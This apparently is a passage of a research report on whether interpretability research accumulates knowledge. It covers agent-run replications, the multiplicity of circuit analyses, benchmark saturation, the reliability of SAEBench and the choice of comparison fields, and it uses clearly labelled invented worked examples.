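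Goldfine's first draft replication covered Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The replication tested six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, less than three weeks after the original came out. Nobody had yet compared the tool's output with replications done by hand, so its results are best treated as leads to check.

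A personal blog post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, tested the same paper's findings on Llama 3.1 8B with code written with Claude's help. It reports meeting 9 of 11 criteria but names only one that failed. That failure was important because steering with the emotion directions had the opposite effect from the original study. The post notes that the correlation was stronger than in the original, but a strong effect in the wrong direction contradicts the causal claim. A score of 9 out of 11 hides this, so researchers should decide in advance which results are essential to a claim.

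### A failed paper or a failed agent

When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the paper may be wrong, or the agent may have been unable to do the work. Figures from machine learning more broadly show how much this uncertainty can affect a reproduction rate. In *PaperDoctor*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to rerun experiments from 40 papers that came with code and data, including ten prominent papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and ten AI-written papers from the venue Agents4Science.

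| | ICML papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Planned experiments | 167 | 86 |
| Experiments that ran | 132 | 18 |
| Matched the published number | 19 | 13 |
| Matches as a share of those that ran | 14% | 72% |
| Matches as a share of all planned | 11% | 15% |

Most of the experiments in the AI-written papers never started, often because the data were restricted. These papers look five times as reliable if one counts only the experiments that ran, but about the same if one counts all of them. Lin and colleagues caution against using these pass rates to rank quality.

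The other 86% of the ICML results may still be correct, because some of those runs came close to the published number and others crashed. Across all 40 papers, the agent matched the published result in 11% of the experiments that required training a model and 39% of those that used an existing one. Training requires the right software, the full dataset and enough computing power, so an agent has more ways to fail. Interpretability studies may be easier to rerun than the ICML average if they analyse a released model, but perhaps not if they train new SAEs.

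Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by testing the agent on findings that people have already replicated by hand. If it fails on many of those, its other failures are only weak evidence against the papers. The test also needs some false claims, such as real findings with the direction of the effect reversed, to measure how often the agent confirms false ones.

Suppose an agent confirms 70% of the known good findings and 10% of the false ones, and then confirms 42% of a new set. (These numbers are invented.) The correction for a classifier's mistakes in citation labels also works here:

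(0.42 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.53

The best estimate is that 53% of the new findings are sound. This assumes that they are as hard to test as the known ones, which may not be true because people tend to replicate easier findings first. A person should therefore look at a sample of the failed attempts and record where each one stopped. An experiment that never ran should count as unfinished, because it is not evidence against the claim.

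### When the original analysis was one of many

A successful replication can prove very little if it copies choices that the original researchers could reasonably have made differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter for circuits. Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

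The study used GPT-2 small and a well-known task in which the model must predict which of two people a sentence will name next, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". To find the circuit behind this behaviour, researchers have to choose how to search for important connections, how to disable the others, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software.

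One of the seven search options crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 7,561 of them, the procedure found a circuit that met its threshold. A fixed program then described each circuit by its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

The descriptions differed in 73% of all possible pairs. The most common description was a large circuit in the early layers (41%), followed by a small circuit in the late layers (28%). Two competent researchers could therefore study the same behaviour in the same model and publish contradictory accounts of where it happens.

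Some of this disagreement is only about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the description, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often, so the circuits weren't arbitrary. Agreeing on a single choice wouldn't solve the problem, since 59% of pairs still disagreed after Mahale fixed the measure of success, the most influential choice.

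Mahale found that the different circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts barely more often than expected by chance. This counts against the objection that they are different views of one mechanism, because circuits that carry out the same computation should succeed and fail on the same prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had found cases in which circuits with different parts did carry out the same computation.

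The study covers one small model and one task. Its exact percentages also depend on the mix of measures sampled, because nearly half of the successful combinations used measures other than the most common one in the sample. Mahale has registered a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper came out.

Suppose there are ten reasonable ways to analyse a circuit, of which six point to the early layers and four to the late ones. The original team happens to use one of the six. A second team that copies every setting will reach the same result, which counts as a success in the funnel. A team that picks one of the other nine ways at random has only a five in nine chance (56%) of agreeing with the original.

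The copy shows that the original team reported its analysis accurately and that the code works, but not that the behaviour happens in the early layers. Changing only the random seed adds little evidence, because seeds accounted for almost none of the disagreement in Mahale's study. To test the claim itself, a replication can run a multiverse analysis like the one suggested for disruption scores, or a random sample of those analyses, and report the share that agree with the original.

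*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why disagreement doesn't always mean somebody made a mistake. A network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and different methods may find different ones. Each team's result could then replicate even if its claim to have found the only mechanism is false.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard statistics of the time, found apparent brain responses. Interpretability methods can produce similar artefacts. Researchers have also obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights by using SAEs and circuit discovery, so the problem with random representations isn't limited to probes.

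An artefact of the method can replicate every time, on every model. A replication should therefore include the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If the copy gives an equally good result, the study should record that the numbers replicated but not count the finding as a success.

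## Comparing interpretability with benchmark-driven fields

In the sample with official track labels, 37% of the citations to interpretability papers came from other interpretability papers. It is hard to tell whether that is high or low without a baseline field, meaning another machine-learning subfield measured in the same way. Benchmarks complicate the comparison with image recognition and machine translation, which are obvious candidates because both have made famous progress. Both fields revolve around benchmarks, while most interpretability research does not. Benchmarks affect which papers researchers cite and whose code they run, so they can make a field look cumulative whether or not its knowledge is growing.

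### How a benchmark-driven field works

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark for predictive models has four parts: a definition of what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Government funders introduced benchmarking to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in support for the field. Koch, Denton and colleagues write in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that the funders wanted to know what their grants were achieving. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that David Aha, then a graduate student, set up an online repository that gave everyone access to the same datasets.

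In image recognition, the best-known benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. An annual challenge began the next year, with every team using the same set-up. A common metric is top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among a model's five best guesses. The best score rose from 73.8% to 98.7% over about ten years, according to *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data* (Bellamy, Beam and Celi, 2020).

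Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that progress adds up quickly when a field combines shared data, code that anyone can rerun exactly, and challenges with a fixed score. A researcher who hears about a new result can rerun it within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves. If it does, the researcher shares the new version, and other teams start from there. If any of the three practices is missing, this cycle breaks down:

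| Missing practice | Consequence | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Teams can't test their methods on the same dataset | Clinical research with private patient records |
| Rerunnable code | Teams can't build on one another's code | The Netflix Challenge, a $1 million contest |
| A challenge with a fixed score | Nobody has defined the task | Exploratory data analysis |

Donoho suggests that deep learning gets too much credit for recent progress in AI, because benchmark challenges had driven large improvements with other methods in earlier decades. He is arguing from long experience, without a controlled comparison. The fields that adopted these practices also received enormous investment and far more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the practices contributed.

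Interpretability has shared libraries and dictionaries but few agreed tasks, so it most resembles exploratory data analysis in Donoho's table. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that researchers in mainstream machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks, whereas interpretability lacks clear signals of success. If Donoho is right, progress in interpretability should accumulate more slowly than in image recognition, even with equally good software.

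### How benchmarks inflate the measurements

A benchmark paper usually compares its method with older ones, so its authors cite those methods and often run their code. *AgentExpt* (2025) found 543,205 links between 108,825 AI papers and the methods they used for comparison, and the reuse rate for such methods has stayed above 70% in recent years. A count of method citations or software dependents would suggest strong accumulation here even if teams ran old methods only to beat them, without using any of their ideas.

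Scores can also rise without anyone learning why. Donoho concedes that a winning entry may be a set of random tweaks that won by chance, and relies on the community's scrutiny to identify such cases. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) expresses less confidence, citing evidence that differences between random seeds can exceed the reported gains and that the winner often depends on the choice of test set.

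#### Narrowing

Benchmarks may also narrow a field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks favour methods whose accuracy rises reliably with scale. They partly blame this for the rapid decline of several other approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, after deep learning took off around 2014. If they are right, even the standard example of a cumulative field discarded many of its earlier methods, so high turnover in interpretability is weaker evidence against accumulation than it seems.

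Koch and colleagues measured whether research communities were concentrating on fewer datasets, using 26,691 papers from 133 communities, each working on a task such as sentiment analysis. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally often and 1 if it uses only one. A community that used one dataset eight times and two others once each would score 0.70 after a correction for small samples. The median across communities was 0.60 in 2020. After controlling for each community's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the trend was weaker in language processing.

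Other studies found that dataset use is similarly concentrated. In every field *DataFinder* (2023) covered, more than half of the papers using a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that a few benchmarks dominate research on recommendation software and that researchers seldom use the many other datasets.

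Someone could calculate the same coefficient for the models and dictionaries that interpretability researchers study. If the value were high, results would be easier to compare, but there would be more doubt about whether they apply to other models.

#### Saturation

Benchmarks also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. They studied 60 language-model benchmarks using the formula

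*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The closer *S* is to 1, the smaller the gap between the top five models relative to the uncertainty in their scores. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, *S* was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as high or very high saturation.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the uncertainty. They used the square root of the number of test questions, not the number itself, to keep huge test sets from dominating the results. If the top five models score between 88% and 90% on 10,000 questions, *S* is 0.82, but it would be practically zero with the full number. When they tried the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the benchmarks' order changed little. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore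 more reliable than the count.

Saturation of a benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task. But researchers may keep running and citing the benchmark long after it has stopped showing which method is better, and those citations would still look like accumulating progress.

### Citing a benchmark without using it

In health AI, a benchmark can be cited far more often than it is used. Bellamy and colleagues reviewed 1,127 publications to find benchmarks for predictions from structured medical records. The best candidate provided a fixed split of intensive-care data and four tasks, including predicting death and length of stay. About 190 works had cited it, but only 19 had tested models with exactly the same set-up.

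Some of the other papers cited the benchmark only as background. Others had changed the data, the split, the task or the rules for excluding patients, so their scores weren't directly comparable. A second benchmark had about 80 citations but offered six sets of features and eight definitions of mortality prediction. As a result, few papers had matching set-ups.

Even among the comparable papers, performance didn't improve significantly on any of the four tasks over about three years. The evidence is limited because few papers attempted some of the tasks, and nobody knows how accurate such predictions could be. Still, the field showed little sign of progress despite having public data, a fixed score and plenty of citations.

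Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, used AI coding agents to reimplement 12 models in a common framework. Newer models didn't consistently beat older ones. The best model used gradient-boosted trees, a technique available for roughly the whole decade they examined. It used millions of features, while earlier versions had used a small set chosen for clinical reasons. So the field had made some progress, though it came from a new use of an old method.

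Their results also suggest that a common set-up makes comparisons more useful. When they changed the dataset or the type of task, 76% to 92% of pairwise model comparisons gave the same result. A study of a baseline field should therefore count papers with comparable set-ups separately from papers that only cite a benchmark.

### Matching the fields

A baseline field should resemble interpretability in the characteristics that affect citations and reuse for reasons unrelated to cumulativeness.

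| Characteristic | What goes wrong without matching | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Age | People have had longer to extend and replicate an older field's results | Compare papers of the same age, and fields at the same stage |
| Size | Authors in a large field have more of its own work to cite | Choose a subfield of similar size, or compare each share with the one expected from size alone |
| Growth | Many papers are too new for anyone to have used, while older ones have unusually many potential users | Follow papers for a fixed period and divide by the number of later papers |
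| Venue mix | Conference papers, workshop papers and forum posts differ in length and citing habits | Compare the same kinds of publication |
| Preprint share | Preprints can attract citations before formal publication, and databases may split the versions | Merge the versions and start counting from the first appearance |

Akhtar and colleagues found that multilingual benchmarks seemed less prone to saturation than English-only ones, but mostly because they were younger. The multilingual benchmarks were 33 months old on average, and the English-only ones were 49 months old.

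Less obviously, faster growth can raise the number of citations per paper, even if later authors are no more inclined to build on earlier work. A field that doubles its output every year will publish six papers over the next two years (2 + 4) for every paper it publishes this year, while a field that grows 10% a year will publish about 2.3 (1.1 + 1.21). Each paper in the faster field therefore has 2.6 times as many later papers that could cite it. Growth also distorts disruption scores.

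The regression by Koch and colleagues is a good example of how to adjust for several characteristics at once. It controls for a community's size and age and allows for lasting differences between communities.

Researchers comparing two fields usually can't match both age and calendar year at once. When image recognition was as young as mechanistic interpretability is now, sharing code was harder and authors didn't write with AI. A study could make two comparisons, one with the fields at the same age and one over the same recent years. If the results differ, changes in publishing habits may be responsible.

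Matching can also remove part of the effect under study. If benchmarks help a field grow, comparing interpretability only with benchmark-driven fields that grew at the same rate would hide some of the benefit of benchmarks. It is therefore best to report the gap between the fields before and after each adjustment.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a study samples 1,000 papers each from interpretability and image recognition. It counts a paper as built on if a later paper in the same field assumes, applies, loads or extends its work. "Older" papers are at least three years old. All the numbers are invented.

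| Type of paper | Interpretability papers | Built on | Image-recognition papers | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older conference papers | 100 | 60% | 600 | 65% |
| Newer conference papers | 300 | 30% | 200 | 34% |
| Older preprints and web articles | 100 | 30% | 100 | 35% |
| Newer preprints and web articles | 500 | 10% | 100 | 12% |
| All papers | 1,000 | 23.0% | 1,000 | 50.5% |

Within each row, the gap between image recognition and interpretability is only 2 to 5 percentage points. Image recognition's total is more than twice as high mostly because the two samples contain different mixes of papers. Half of the interpretability sample consists of new preprints and web articles, which few people have built on in either field.

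To match the fields, the study can give image recognition the same mix as interpretability:

0.10 × 65% + 0.30 × 34% + 0.10 × 35% + 0.50 × 12% = 26.2%

The gap shrinks from 27.5 points to 3.2. The standard error of the matched gap is about 2.3 points, so there may be no real difference. Much of that uncertainty comes from the last row, where only 100 image-recognition papers now get half the weight. A larger sample of new preprints would reduce the uncertainty more than another 1,000 papers chosen in the old proportions.

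This adjustment accounts for the age of papers and where they appeared, but not for the size or growth of the fields, or for benchmark comparisons. Suppose a third of the image-recognition papers counted as built on in each row, and a tenth of the interpretability papers, qualify only because later teams ran their methods for comparison. Without those papers, image recognition falls to 17.5% and interpretability to 20.7%, which reverses their order. The study should publish both versions, since some teams learn from the methods they run for comparison.

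### Existing data on language-processing topics

*Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (Zhang, 2025) compares citation rates for interpretability and neighbouring fields, using papers from three leading conferences between 1979 and 2024. Zhang used GPT-4o to sort the 21,104 papers that had a match in OpenAlex into 25 topics, then divided the average number of citations to each topic's papers by the average for all papers. A score above 1 means that a topic's papers are cited more than average.

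Language modelling was the only topic to score above 1 for academic citations, patents, media coverage and policy documents alike. Interpretability was one of six topics to score above 1 for both media coverage and policy documents. Zhang also counted forks of the code repositories that accompanied 7,113 of the papers. Language modelling scored highest on this measure by a wide margin, and interpretability wasn't among the other topics Zhang singled out for high scores.

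These scores can't settle how interpretability compares, because Zhang didn't adjust them for the age of the papers. A topic with many recent papers has had less time to collect citations and forks. Mosbach and colleagues avoided this by comparing papers from the same year. Zhang's academic citations also come from every field in OpenAlex, so they measure how widely people cite a topic, not whether its own researchers build on it. The policy scores are also fragile because they are based on only 1,223 links across all 25 topics.

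With the same data, a researcher could compare papers year by year and count only the citations from within each topic. Labelling a sample of those citations by purpose would give a rough baseline, drawn from several neighbouring topics, to compare interpretability against.

### Interpretability's own benchmarks

Interpretability has started to acquire benchmarks. SAEBench, which Chanin (2026) calls the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scores SAEs on real language models. Nobody knows the correct features of these models, so SAEBench relies on indirect tests. SynthSAEBench avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. It scores how closely an SAE's directions match the known ones and whether the SAE's features activate at the right times.

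AxBench compares ways of steering language models. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability methods on this benchmark. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores methods for finding circuits and methods for locating the variables a model uses in a computation.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Signs of use since release |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | SAEs, through probing, feature labelling and interventions | It has gained a larger probing test based on other researchers' work, and Chanin has audited it |
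| AxBench | Steering methods, alongside prompting and fine-tuning | Orgad and colleagues and Chanin cite its results |
| MIB | Methods for finding circuits and variables | Orgad and colleagues cite it as filling a gap |
| SynthSAEBench | Recovery of known artificial features | SAELens includes it, and its developers have scored five SAE designs |

The entries for AxBench and MIB are citation counts, which, as in health AI, may greatly exceed actual use. The number of outside teams that have run each benchmark with its published settings would be better evidence.

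SynthSAEBench has clearer signs of use, but mostly by people close to it. Chanin, who helped create it, announced its addition to SAELens in an April 2026 post with Lin and colleagues on Neuronpedia's blog. The post says the developers will also score new SAE designs as people add them. If those designs come from other groups, SynthSAEBench will start to work as a shared challenge.

#### The 2026 reliability study

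Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, checked six of its tests in three ways. The first was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. Scores on the larger probing test varied by about 0.2% of their average, while scores on one version of Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) varied by 23%. TPP deletes the features linked to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this damages a classifier for that category more than classifiers for similar categories.

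Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training, when scores on a good test should rise. In some settings, scores fell as training went on, both on TPP and on Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which measures whether deleting certain features removes a deliberate bias from a classifier.

The tests also often failed to distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured how well the SAE reproduces activations, and Delisle and Tan had found that this can be a misleading guide to quality. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

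Chanin ran versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tests on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench's artificial data. SAEs that had recovered more of the true features generally had higher probing scores, but not higher TPP scores at the standard setting. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR to evaluate SAEs.

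This last check isn't conclusive, because artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that affect the tests. The failures of TPP and SCR during training on a real model don't have this limitation and are hard to excuse.

The audit matters for measuring accumulation because, as Chanin points out, SAE designs advance through small comparisons on these tests, and later work builds on whichever variant won. If a variant won because of a lucky seed, the papers that extend it will still look cumulative. The steady improvement of SAE designs is some of the best evidence for the accumulation hypothesis, but it is therefore less certain than it appears from the citations. Improvements that fix a specific defect and pass a direct test for it are more certain.

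#### What else could serve as a fixed score

Orgad and colleagues propose practical criteria that could be used instead of a leaderboard. These include beating standard alternatives such as prompting, working across settings and random seeds, and leaving a model's other abilities intact. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described them as insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues still want to leave room for exploratory work.

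*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) proposes that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. If every doctor in a translation model's training examples is a man, and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active for all of them might represent the profession or the gender. Only new examples could separate the two explanations. Researchers could turn such tests into a benchmark by publishing predictions about unfamiliar inputs and scoring how many come true. This score would measure understanding more directly than most leaderboards do, though researchers might start choosing claims whose predictions are easy to get right.

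### Choosing at least two baselines

Fields that rely less on benchmarks each have their own problems as baselines. In learning theory, which uses mathematics to study what algorithms can learn, a new theorem often depends on earlier ones, so the field is a good baseline for findings that later researchers use as premises. It is a poor baseline for software and dictionaries, because a theorist may need neither. Replication also means something different in learning theory, because readers can check a proof line by line.

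Adversarial robustness, the study of how models handle inputs designed to fool them, is closer to interpretability. Its researchers run experiments on trained models and release software, and a new attack can show that an earlier defence never worked, much as later work can show that an interpretability method produces artefacts. However, the field also reports scores against standard attacks, so it is only partly free of benchmark effects.

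Software engineering is a possible baseline outside machine learning. Cusati and Brown cite an attempt to run 131 research tools from two software engineering conferences, in which only 76 ran successfully. The results of an equivalent test of interpretability code would be easy to understand, but citation figures would be harder to compare because the two fields have different citing habits.

A study should use at least two different kinds of baseline. Image recognition and adversarial robustness would suit most measurements, with learning theory added for findings. The researchers should choose these fields before seeing any results and match each one to interpretability separately. If interpretability falls behind image recognition but keeps up with adversarial robustness, benchmarks are a likely explanation for the gap. If it falls well behind both after matching, there is a much stronger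 case that it accumulates unusually slowly.
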